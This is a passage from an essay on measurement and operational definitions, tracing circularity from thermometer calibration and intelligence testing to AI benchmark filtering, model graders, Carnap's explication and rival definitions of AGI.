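Bridgman found one of the best examples of theory in measurement himself. General relativity predicts that clocks run slow near a heavy body. At the surface of the Sun, a clock should lose about two millionths of its time, or roughly a minute a year. Nobody can put a clock there, but atoms on the Sun give off light as they vibrate, and slower vibrations make redder light. Astronomers can therefore look for a shift towards red:

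1. Clocks near the Sun run slow.
2. An atom is a clock.
3. Light from atoms on the Sun is therefore slightly redder than light from the same atoms on Earth.

Bridgman asked what finding the shift would prove. It might show that general relativity is true, or that an atom is a clock. It might also show only that atoms and their surroundings are connected in some particular way, in which case both premises could be false. If astronomers found no shift, they would have to give up one of the premises but would not know which.

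Physicists trust a clock because the laws of physics imply that its mechanism runs evenly, but they also use clocks to test those laws. They therefore can't establish that a clock runs evenly before relying on the laws it is used to test.

An operationist might stipulate that atoms are clocks, much as Einstein stipulated that light takes equal times to travel from A to M and from B to M. The shift would then test relativity alone, but whether atoms are clocks would be a matter of choice. Later experiments gave evidence that they are. In 1960, physicists at Harvard measured the shift in gamma rays from iron nuclei over a height of 22.5 metres and found it to be about 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵, close to the prediction. In 1976, a clock based on hydrogen atoms, carried up on a rocket, also showed the predicted effect. If these were not good clocks, gravity would have to disturb two different kinds of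 vibration by the amounts that relativity predicts for clocks.

### Which liquid expands evenly?

Chang calls the general difficulty "the problem of nomic measurement", meaning measurement that relies on a law. NYU's lecture notes on his book set it out in four steps, which for temperature are:

1. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. She cannot observe X directly, so she infers it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of a liquid in a tube.
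3. For this she needs a law, X = f(Y), that gives the temperature for each height.
4. To test the law she has to compare values of Y with values of X, but she has no values of X until she has the law.

Someone calibrating a thermometer cannot rely on felt warmth, because touch gives only a rough order from cold to hot. She also cannot simply mark the tube at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space evenly, because thermometers filled with different liquids then give different readings between those points.

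Scientists had to learn a good deal about boiling before "put the thermometer in boiling water" was a complete instruction. In *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Granados Mateo (2026) describes how the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc suspected that dissolved air was involved, and spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually got a steadier standard from the steam above boiling water, at a fixed pressure.

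De Luc found a way to work out the temperature of water without a thermometer. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water should be halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. In this mixture, a thermometer filled with mercury read 38.6, one with olive oil 37.8, one with alcohol 33.7 and one with water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

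De Luc's method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. Two scientists who thought of heat as a kind of fluid disagreed with him in opposite directions. John Dalton argued that the mixture must be hotter than 40 degrees, and René-Just Haüy's theory implied that it was cooler. If Haüy was right, mercury's reading of 38.6 could have been exactly correct. To settle the matter, someone would have to measure the heat needed to warm water from 10 to 11 degrees and from 70 to 71, which requires a thermometer with equal degrees. Physicists now know that the amount varies by only about 1 percent between freezing and boiling, so De Luc's assumption was nearly right, though he could not have shown it.

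### Regnault's thermometers

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another when their makers vary the details. Mercury thermometers failed. When an air thermometer read 250°C, four mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass read between 250.05 and 253.00°C. At 350°C, the two he could still compare read 354.0 and 360.5°C. Air thermometers did much better. Two filled with air at different densities never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees up to 340°C.

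This test needs hardly any theory of heat, but it does need what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has only one value in a given situation. Someone who holds claim (a) can't use the principle to object to mercury thermometers, because on that view each kind of glass defines its own temperature.

Regnault's method was still partly circular. Some of the air in his apparatus sat in thin connecting tubes, and he used mercury thermometers to measure its temperature. This introduced little error, because the tubes held very little air and mercury and air thermometers agree well at moderate temperatures.

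Regnault had good grounds for rejecting mercury as a single standard at high temperatures. But as other NYU notes on Chang's book point out, he did not show that air expands evenly with temperature. Suppose someone relabels every air thermometer by squaring the reading and dividing by 100. Freezing stays at 0 and boiling at 100, but 50 becomes 25. The relabelled thermometers still agree with one another, so his test can't show which labels mark equal steps of temperature.

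The test might also have been inconclusive. At one point, an air thermometer read 320.7 and a thermometer filled with another gas read 317.7. If thermometers filled with that other gas had agreed among themselves as well as air thermometers did, Regnault would have had two consistent standards and no way to choose between them.

The philosopher Mariam Thalos thinks critics exaggerate how much measurement depends on theory. In *The Logic of Measurement*, Thalos (2023) distinguishes whether a quantity can be measured on a certain kind of scale from whether a particular reading is accurate. Theory may affect the second question, but she argues that observation and mathematics can settle the first without any theory of heat. If two thermometers consistently put three objects in different orders, at least one is not measuring temperature. If they give the same order with different spacing, they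 measure the same quantity under different labels. If physicists had chosen a logarithmic scale, they would have discovered the same gas law and written it differently.

She seems to be right about order. A water thermometer falls as it warms from 1 to 4 degrees, because water contracts over that range, and nobody needs a theory of heat to see that it disagrees with other thermometers. But De Luc asked about spacing, and calling that a matter of labels means accepting the view of the physicist Ernst Mach, who held that there is no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people choose a standard. Physicists did once have two scales that agreed on order but differed in spacing. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale in 1848 and replaced it a few years later with another, and the first is roughly a logarithm of the second. He made the change because of new work on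 heat and energy, so the choice of which degrees counted as equal did depend on theory.

### Questions that older children get right

Psychologists who build a test face the same circularity. They want to measure an ability through answers to questions, but they need some idea of how the ability shows itself in order to choose the questions.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, psychologists first selected items for intelligence tests partly by whether older children answered them correctly more often, because they assumed that intelligence grows during childhood. Suppose a psychologist writes 200 questions and keeps the 60 that meet this criterion. Average scores on her test will rise with age, but she can't cite this as evidence that intelligence does. Similarly, the psychologists who revised the Stanford–Binet intelligence test in 1937 dropped questions on which boys and girls differed widely,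 so their nearly equal averages on that test are not evidence that the sexes are equally intelligent.

A psychologist can also discard every question that correlates poorly with the rest and then point out that the remaining ones correlate well with each other. Cronbach and Meehl warn that such consistency can even lower a test's validity. A test of "mathematical ability" made up entirely of problems about draining tanks would be very consistent, but it would cover only one kind of problem.

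Some evidence is still informative despite the selection. If the psychologist chose her 60 questions by age alone, and children who score high on them learn a new card game faster than others of the same age, that result could easily have been different.

### Where to lay the blame

Suppose a psychologist predicts that children with high scores on an intelligence test will learn a card game faster, and they don't. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations: the test does not measure intelligence, the theory that intelligent children learn such games faster is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. The prediction follows only from all the assumptions together, so its failure shows that at least one is false but not which one. Duhem had made the same point about physics, where he thought an experiment could refute only a group of hypotheses as a whole.

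When a planet strays from its calculated path, the theory may be wrong, or an unknown planet may be pulling on it. When Uranus strayed, astronomers kept Newton's theory, looked for another planet, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped predict Neptune, proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's path with a new theory of gravity.

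When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl advise considering how well the theory and the test are each already supported. If the theory has passed many varied tests, the psychologist should suspect her new questionnaire. If the questionnaire has a long record of success, she should suspect the theory. They thought most cases in psychology lay in between. One of their examples involved a theory and a test that few psychologists would now defend: a psychoanalytic theory that traced paranoia to repressed homosexuality, and supposed signs of homosexuality in what patients saw in inkblots. If paranoid patients did not show more of these signs, they wrote, the bridge between the two was undependable and one end needed "solider ground".

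Freiesleben usually suspects the benchmark first because AI researchers are only beginning to develop ways of checking benchmarks. This is sensible for now, but someone who always did it could protect any theory of reasoning by rejecting the tests that contradict it.

For operationists, a test defines the ability it measures, so they cannot say that it measures the ability badly. Suppose they define mathematical reasoning by scores on benchmark W, and a well-run study finds that high scores do not predict good accounting work. They then have to conclude that mathematical reasoning does not help with accounting, even if W's answer key is full of mistakes.

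### Adjusting both sides

The main reply to the circle is that scientists can start with a rough measure, use it to improve the theory, and then use the theory to improve the measure. Chang calls this "epistemic iteration". According to Tal, nobody can answer the questions "what is quantity X?" and "what counts as measuring X?" separately, but scientists can answer them together over successive rounds.

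The rod and the thermometer show why this can work. A steel rod grows by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree. If a physicist's guess about the rod's temperature is wrong by 20 degrees, her lengths are off by

20 × 0.000012 = 0.00024, or 0.024 percent.

Using that rod to mark a thermometer would, at worst, make a reading near 100 degrees wrong by a few hundredths of a degree. She can then use the thermometer to correct the rod, leaving an error in length of less than a millionth. Each round starts from a smaller error than the last. But someone who holds claim (a) can't give this reply, because for him the uncorrected rod gave the right length by definition.

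Cronbach and Meehl give a psychological example. A researcher's first test of intelligence includes vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, finding similarities, reaction time and two other simple tasks. Only the first four correlate, so she concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Later she finds that a puzzle with patterned blocks, explained entirely by gestures, goes with the same four. She has to change her mind again. Her first idea of intelligence determined which tasks she tried, but it did not determine how they would correlate. (Tal doubts that repeated adjustment will work as well for questionnaires about well-being, where ethical judgments also affect what the questionnaire should measure.)

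A second reply appeals to agreement between methods that make different assumptions. Granados Mateo describes how the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, with alcohol thermometers and with an electrical device made of bismuth and copper. All gave about −40°C. Each method relied on an unproved law, but the laws were about different things, so it would be odd if they were all wrong by the same amount. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption. For example, two mercury thermometers made of the same glass may agree perfectly because they have the same error.

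A measurement is viciously circular when an assumption built into it guarantees the result that someone then cites in support of that assumption. De Luc's experiment with airless water avoids this problem. He presumably used a thermometer marked on the assumption that water boils at a fixed point, yet he still measured liquid water well above that point. Citing the rise of intelligence scores with age in support of the assumption built into the tests is viciously circular, because that assumption guarantees the rise.

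Bridgman's example was the diameter of the electron, which physicists had calculated from the equations of electricity to be about 10⁻¹³ centimetres. To check whether those equations hold at such tiny distances, physicists would have to measure lengths there, but their only way to get such lengths was to calculate them from the same equations. Bridgman called this "a vicious circle". To break it, physicists needed another way to measure the length, not just more careful calculation.

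### A benchmark made of failures

Benchmark designers also make many choices before they test a model. Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, argue that these choices often rest on tacit, untested assumptions. They want designers to describe each choice, justify it and supply evidence for it. For example, stereotyping benchmarks check whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences. One item is the claim that most people in Afghanistan, a country next to Pakistan, are Muslim. The claim is true, so a model's preference for it may reflect factual knowledge rather than stereotyping.

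Benchmark designers often choose questions that current models get wrong. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit questions. About 13,000 questions that the leading models of the time answered incorrectly went on to human reviewers. GPT-4o, one of the models used as a filter, later scored about 3 percent. *Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledges that this selection partly explains such low scores.

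The filter is also more likely to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the answers to about 29 percent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A later review by the exam's own team estimated expert disagreement at about 18 percent for a similar group of questions. Filtering may not be the only cause, because reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

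Suppose the designers of W start with 4,100 problems, of which 100 have wrong keys. They run a model that solves 90 percent of the 4,000 sound problems and never matches a wrong key, and they keep everything it fails:

- sound problems: 10 percent of 4,000 = 400;
- problems with wrong keys: all 100.

W now has its 500 problems, but the share with wrong answer keys has risen from 2.4 to 20 percent. The model used for filtering scores 0 if it gives the same answers again. A second model, which also solves 90 percent of sound problems but makes its mistakes independently, should solve about 360 of the 400 sound problems in W and score 72 percent, even though the two models are equally good at the original problems. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gap would usually be smaller, but part of any difference on W would still come from which model was used to choose the problems.

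Filtering is reasonable if the designers only want a hard test that leaves room for improvement, but they could not then cite the low scores as evidence that models reason badly. They could reduce the damage by checking the answer keys independently and reporting scores on a random sample of the unfiltered problems.

### A model as examiner

The other practice is to have a language model grade the answers. A model can accept "15 minutes" where an exact-match program would accept only "15", and it can grade essays and code that have no single right answer. In *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and divided the work into 8,316 requirements. A model graded these because experts would have taken a very long time to do it by hand.

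OpenAI compared the model's grades with human experts' grades on a separate set of attempts. The best grader reached an F1 score of 0.83. This score combines the share of attempts passed by the grader that the experts also passed with the share of attempts passed by the experts that the grader also passed. If the two shares are equal, each is 83 percent. The comparison provides some outside support for the grader, but it treats the experts' judgment as the standard, and experts can be wrong.

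If W's designers use a grader that credits 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, a model that is right 80 percent of the time will score

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78.

Errors of this kind do limited harm as long as they are the same for every model. But suppose the grader has no key, and a model built by the same company tends to share its misunderstandings. Both read "half empty" as "empty", so the grader accepts 30 minutes for the draining tank. If it credits 40 percent of this model's wrong answers, the model will score

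0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84.

It has gained six points without solving another problem. A model that gives the correct answer, 15, will lose the point, and another grader from the same company may well make the same mistake. To find the mistake, the designers need a grader that does not make it, such as a person who divides 120 by 8 by hand.

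## Whether operational definitions change the subject

In 2005 astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune that turned out to be more massive than Pluto. They had no agreed definition of "planet", so they could not settle by observation whether Eris was the tenth planet. The next year the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. The Union was proposing a new concept for astronomers to use rather than reporting what people meant by "planet", since schoolchildren had counted Pluto as a planet for decades.

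An operationist can likewise offer his definitions as proposals for how to use a word. Many objections to operationism treat "length is what the ruler gives" as a claim about what "length" already means. If it is a proposal, the operationist can agree that people have meant more by the word. Bridgman did not present his definitions as proposals, since he wrote about what "we mean" by a concept. But Boring's definition of intelligence fits this reading, because he meant it only as a starting point.

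### Carnap's four requirements

Carnap gave the standard account of such proposals in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the method explication, the replacement of a vague concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum). Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides it into two steps. The explicator first says informally which concept he wants to replace, with examples of what it clearly does and doesn't cover. Then he states rules for using the replacement.

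The informal step is easy to neglect. Philosophers had long argued over the right definition of probability, and Carnap concluded that many of them were trying to replace different concepts. Some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, as when a detective says that the butler is probably guilty. Others meant how often something happens in the long run, such as a die landing on six. Carnap thought that no broader concept covered both.

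An explicatum should meet four requirements to a sufficient degree:

- Similarity: people can use it in most cases where they used the old concept, though "considerable differences are permitted".
- Exactness: its rules are precise and connect it with a system of other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps scientists to state many general laws, which is what Hempel called systematic import.
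- Simplicity: its definition and its laws are simple. Carnap used this mainly to choose between concepts that do about equally well otherwise.

One of Carnap's examples is "fish", which once covered more or less any animal that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a concept Carnap called *piscis*, which covers cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills all their lives. These animals have far more in common with one another than sea animals in general do, so the new concept can be used to state more laws. To get those laws, zoologists accepted a concept less similar to the old one. Carnap insisted that they had changed the rules for using a word rather than corrected a factual error about whales, although discoveries about animals gave them the reason for the change.

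His other main example is the replacement of "warmer", as judged by touch, with "temperature". A physicist can calculate the difference in pressure between two gases if she has their temperatures, but not if she knows only that one is warmer. Quantities are therefore usually more fruitful than comparisons, but Carnap did not think a number was enough to make a concept fruitful. Psychologists had sometimes defined a quantity by describing tests exactly, then discarded it when they failed to find the laws they hoped for.

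Carnap did not call such a quantity false or meaningless. He wrote of explications in general that "the question whether the solution is right or wrong makes no good sense", and that people should instead ask whether a solution is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

By this standard some operational definitions do very well. Brun mentions the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs's definition of hardness, by which one mineral is harder than another if it scratches it. This agrees with the ordinary judgment that quartz is harder than chalk. But it drops the idea that hard things are difficult to break, since diamond ranks as the hardest mineral on Mohs's scale and a hammer can shatter it. That omission hardly matters when identifying a rock in a quarry, but it would matter when choosing a material for hammers.

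### Intelligence as a sprint

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) gives an example of an explication that fails. Suppose psychologists define intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. The definition is simple and exact to a hundredth of a second, and it may even be fruitful, because sprint times vary regularly with age, muscle and training. But if a school announced that its pupils had become more intelligent because their average time had dropped from 17 seconds to 16, parents would object that running speed is not what they mean by intelligence.

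Defining cleverness as speed fails Carnap's requirement of similarity, and his wording suggests a way to show this by counting cases. Psychologists could take 1,000 pairs of adults whose friends agree about which of the two is cleverer. If cleverness and speed are unrelated, the cleverer adult will be faster in only about 500 pairs. By contrast, if people compared the warmth of 1,000 pairs of objects by touch, thermometer readings would match their judgments in nearly all of them.

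However, an operational definition can agree with the original concept in most cases and still change the subject. Suppose the pairs are children aged from 5 to 15. Older children usually reason better and run faster, so the stopwatch might agree with the teachers about most pairs, but only because of age. People use the concept of intelligence to explain why one child finds algebra easy and to predict who will learn chess quickly. Once the children's ages are known, sprint times help with neither. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, therefore takes similarity between the old and new concepts to concern their function more than the things they apply to, quoting Brun's phrase that the new concept "performs the explicandum's function".

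### Strawson and the pocketknife

An ordinary concept may have several functions, and a scientific replacement may take over only one. The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson based an objection on this in 1963. He held that rules for using an exact scientific concept don't help someone puzzled by an ordinary one, and that to offer such rules is "to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a person who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

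Pinder reconstructs the objection with the example of a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that just one of them is wrong. It appears to follow that the plate is neither warm nor cold, nor anything in between, which is hard to believe. If a thermometer reads 30°C, there is no puzzle about the plate's temperature, because nobody expects a hand to be a reliable thermometer. But switching to temperature leaves the puzzle about warmth unsolved, and Pinder quotes Justus's remark that "[d]esertion does not constitute illumination". We can't tell from the reading which step of the argument was mistaken or why it looked right.

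The explicator could choose a replacement closer to the ordinary concept, for example by calling a plate warm if it would feel warm to a typical healthy person at room temperature. This helps, because it suggests that Jessica and Luke each take themselves to be typical. Strawson answers that the explicator then has to explain how people ordinarily use "warm", and that this explanation solves the puzzle with or without a new concept.

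Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist uses a microtome to cut very thin slices for the microscope, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife correctly. Patrick Maher, who defends explication, pointed out in 2007 that this comparison misses Strawson's point, because Strawson was writing about people who are puzzled by ordinary language, and the bacteriologist has no such puzzle about pocketknives.

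Whether a replacement changes the subject therefore depends on what someone wanted to know. A school that needs software to check pupils' arithmetic is in the bacteriologist's position. It has no interest in the ordinary concept of reasoning, and a score on a well-made test may be most of what it needs. But suppose a person reads a model's answers and wonders whether it reasons or merely imitates reasoning. She is puzzled by the concept itself, and she cannot answer that question with a test score of 86 percent. This is awkward for operationists, who had promised to settle or dissolve such disputes.

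Maher has a better defence of explication. He argues that a philosopher can prove something about the exact concept and then check whether a parallel argument works for the vague one. Pinder accepts that this can be useful but notes that it requires keeping both concepts. An operationist who holds claim (a), that the procedure is the whole meaning, cannot keep both. If he defines reasoning by benchmark scores, he has no other concept of reasoning for which to check a parallel argument.

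### How much may change

Brun treats a concept as a word together with the rules for using it, so new rules always give a new concept, even if the word stays the same, and every explication changes the concept to some extent. He judges an explication by whether the new concept can replace the old one in the contexts that matter for a particular theory, and allows that several replacements may be adequate.

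In 2018 the philosopher Herman Cappelen defended the more relaxed view that topics are coarser than meanings, so people can keep discussing the same topic while exactly what a word applies to shifts. Suppose a sailor who counts whales as fish and a zoologist who doesn't both say that fish are getting scarcer in the North Sea. A newspaper could fairly report that they said the same thing. Cappelen thought that where a topic ends varies with the context, and he offered no formula for it. That seems true of ordinary conversation, but it leaves operationists without a procedure for deciding whether their own definitions have changed the subject.

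Some concepts tolerate replacement better than others. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) compares two from the theory of computing. Alan Turing's exact account of an effective procedure, meaning one that someone could carry out by following rules mechanically, is a model of successful explication. "Feasible", which applies to computations that a real machine could finish in a reasonable time, has proved harder. Computer scientists usually replace it with "takes polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, n. This is a fruitful concept, but it departs from ordinary judgment in both directions:

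- A procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as feasible. For an input of size 10 it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could ever finish.
- A procedure that takes 1.001ⁿ steps counts as infeasible. For an input of size 1,000 it needs about 3 steps.

The paper concludes that making such a concept exact often means favoring one of its uses over others, and that the choice is up to the explicator. Mathematical reasoning looks more like feasibility than like Turing's case, since people use the phrase for everything from adding up a bill to finding a new proof.

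### A proposal that people can turn down

An operationist who treats his definition as a proposal escapes the charge of misreporting what words mean. He also improves his claim that scientists replace measures rather than correct them, because he can use Carnap's requirements to explain what makes one replacement better than another.

If an operational definition is only a proposal, people can reject it. Someone could define intelligence by the 100-metre sprint and say "that is what I mean by it", but nobody would have to accept the definition as an account of intelligence. To defend a better one, the operationist has to argue that it resembles the old concept closely enough, which means admitting that the old concept had content of its own. That admission contradicts claim (a). He also can no longer use claim (b) to end disputes quickly, because two people who cannot name a test that would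 settle whether a model reasons may still disagree, with good arguments on each side, about which test would best replace the old concept.

Benchmark W, as a replacement for "mathematical reasoning", does unevenly on the four requirements:

- Similarity is poor. A model that solves most of the problems scores higher than one that solves few, as people would expect. But people also call it mathematical reasoning when someone proves a theorem or notices that a problem has no solution, and W tests neither. The model that memorised the key gets full marks.
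- Exactness is only half satisfied. The scoring rules are precise, but Carnap also wanted connections with other scientific concepts, and "matches the key" has hardly any.
- Fruitfulness is unproven. Scores on W may turn out to predict something useful, such as how well a model checks invoices, but someone has to find out.
- Simplicity looks good, because the score is a single division. The full definition, however, includes 500 problems and their answers.

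Overall this is a poor explication, but it is much better if the evaluator explicates a more modest concept. For example, W is a reasonable replacement for "able to solve short school word problems", provided the model has not seen the answers.

### A definition between the word and the test

Hanna Wallach and colleagues recommend making such choices openly. In *Position* (2025), they argue that evaluating generative AI raises the same problems as measuring democracy or ideology, and they adapt a scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. It has four levels:

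1. The background concept is everything that people understand by a word.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, chosen for some purpose, that specifies what to measure.
3. The measurement instruments are the procedures, such as a set of problems and a scoring program.
4. The measurements are the results.

Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers might define it by patterns such as comparing a group to animals, objects or diseases, and then count those patterns in a model's output. Someone may object to the definition because it leaves out slurs, and people with disabilities may object because it leaves out calling them "inspirational". If a software bug omits one pattern from the count, however, the instrument is at fault and the definition can stay as it is. They complain that AI researchers often go from the background concept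 to the instrument without a definition in between, which makes the two kinds of fault hard to tell apart.

Mathematics benchmarks start from different ideas of mathematical ability. MATH starts from "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. *The Benchmark Trap* notes that the users of such measures also have different aims. Software engineers want to know how accurate a model will be in their application, while cognitive scientists want to compare it with human thought. Each group could write its own systematized concept, keeping the part of the ordinary concept that it needs. The rest would remain in the background concept, where anyone could see what was left out and argue for including it. A capability defined by a test score includes only what happens to be in the test, and its users have no separate statement of what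 they left out.

### Six definitions of intelligence

Chen applies Carnap's requirements to intelligence, looking for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI systems. The six candidates are IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. Chen rejects any definition that does badly on even one requirement.

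The definition "Intelligence is what IQ tests test" keeps the idea that people differ in intelligence by degrees, and the connection between intelligence and success at school. It leaves out creativity and emotional sensitivity, which the tests mostly don't measure. It also implies that babies, dogs and people who cannot read have no intelligence, or at least none covered by the definition.

Chen also cites the Flynn effect, the steady rise in average IQ scores of between 5 and 25 points a generation. If the rise is 15 points, someone with an average score today would score 115 by the standards of a generation ago, higher than about 84 percent of people at the time. By the operational definition, the average person has become that much more intelligent, which many researchers do not believe.

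The definition has been fruitful for research on people, but Chen doubts that it would be for research on AI. Engineers have built programs specifically to solve IQ problems, and a high score from such a program doesn't indicate what else it can do. Chen also doesn't find the definition simple, since an IQ score is a weighted combination of many subtests, adjusted to the scores of other people.

Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This definition covers animals and machines as well as people, but it seems to include something that the ordinary concept leaves out. If two people forecast the weather equally well and only one owns a farm, the farmer may benefit more, but few people would call her more intelligent. Chen would have to define "ability to benefit" so that it excludes owning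 land.

A single definition may also not be enough. Carnap ended up with two concepts of probability, and psychologists comparing children might likewise do better with a different concept of intelligence from the one engineers use to compare models. Chen worries that using one word for both concepts would cause misunderstandings, but separate names would prevent most of them.

### Has artificial general intelligence arrived?

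Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI as broadly capable as a person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI qualifies if it matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test covers ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 percent of the total. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, such as what a user told it the day before. As of August 2026, the paper's website still gave scores for only these two models.

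Hendrycks and colleagues' definition keeps the breadth that people expect of general intelligence. It deliberately leaves out physical skills and job-specific expertise, and its examples are all in English. It also drops the general factor at the top of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which is what psychologists have usually meant by general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has largely ignored the research on human tests, although that research already had a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues do take their list of ten abilities from that research, but they add up the scores, and a total doesn't require the abilities to have anything in common.

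They also give up some exactness. W has 500 fixed problems, whereas they describe types of task, give examples, and let graders use the best tests available at the time. They accept that different graders may reach different totals. In return, a model cannot get full marks just by memorising published answers. Although they speak of "operationalizing" AGI, their method falls some way short of the fully specified procedure Bridgman demanded.

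The total depends on how someone combines the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that an AI could score 90 percent overall with no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explores other ways of combining the scores, based on the idea that general intelligence requires adequate performance in every area. A strict version is to multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. GPT-5's total then falls from 57 percent to 0, because one of its scores is 0. Both totals come from the same answers, so no further test of GPT-5 could show which is right. People can only argue about which is more satisfactory, for example by asking whether an assistant that forgets every conversation is more than halfway to matching an educated adult.

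In September 2026, OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Gary Marcus, who worked on the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

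Forrester, a consultancy, agreed with Huang's conclusion and did supply a definition. That definition, published a year earlier, describes AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. But Forrester divides AGI into stages, and the one it thinks Astra has reached requires only that the software work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Because this stage requires neither autonomy nor generality, it has the weakest claim of the definitions discussed here to still be about AGI.

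Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on human psychology or on learning new skills efficiently did not. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones says that three leading proposals "are three quantities" rather than estimates of the same one.

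Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition and who profits from the way it classifies AI systems. Huang's company sells the chips that AI models run on. Someone who stands to profit can still propose a good definition, but readers have a reason to check what it leaves out. Researchers can test whether Astra remembers last week's conversations, but whether an AI has to remember them to count as AGI depends on what people want the concept for. An employer who hopes to hand over a six-month project has good reason to require that memory.
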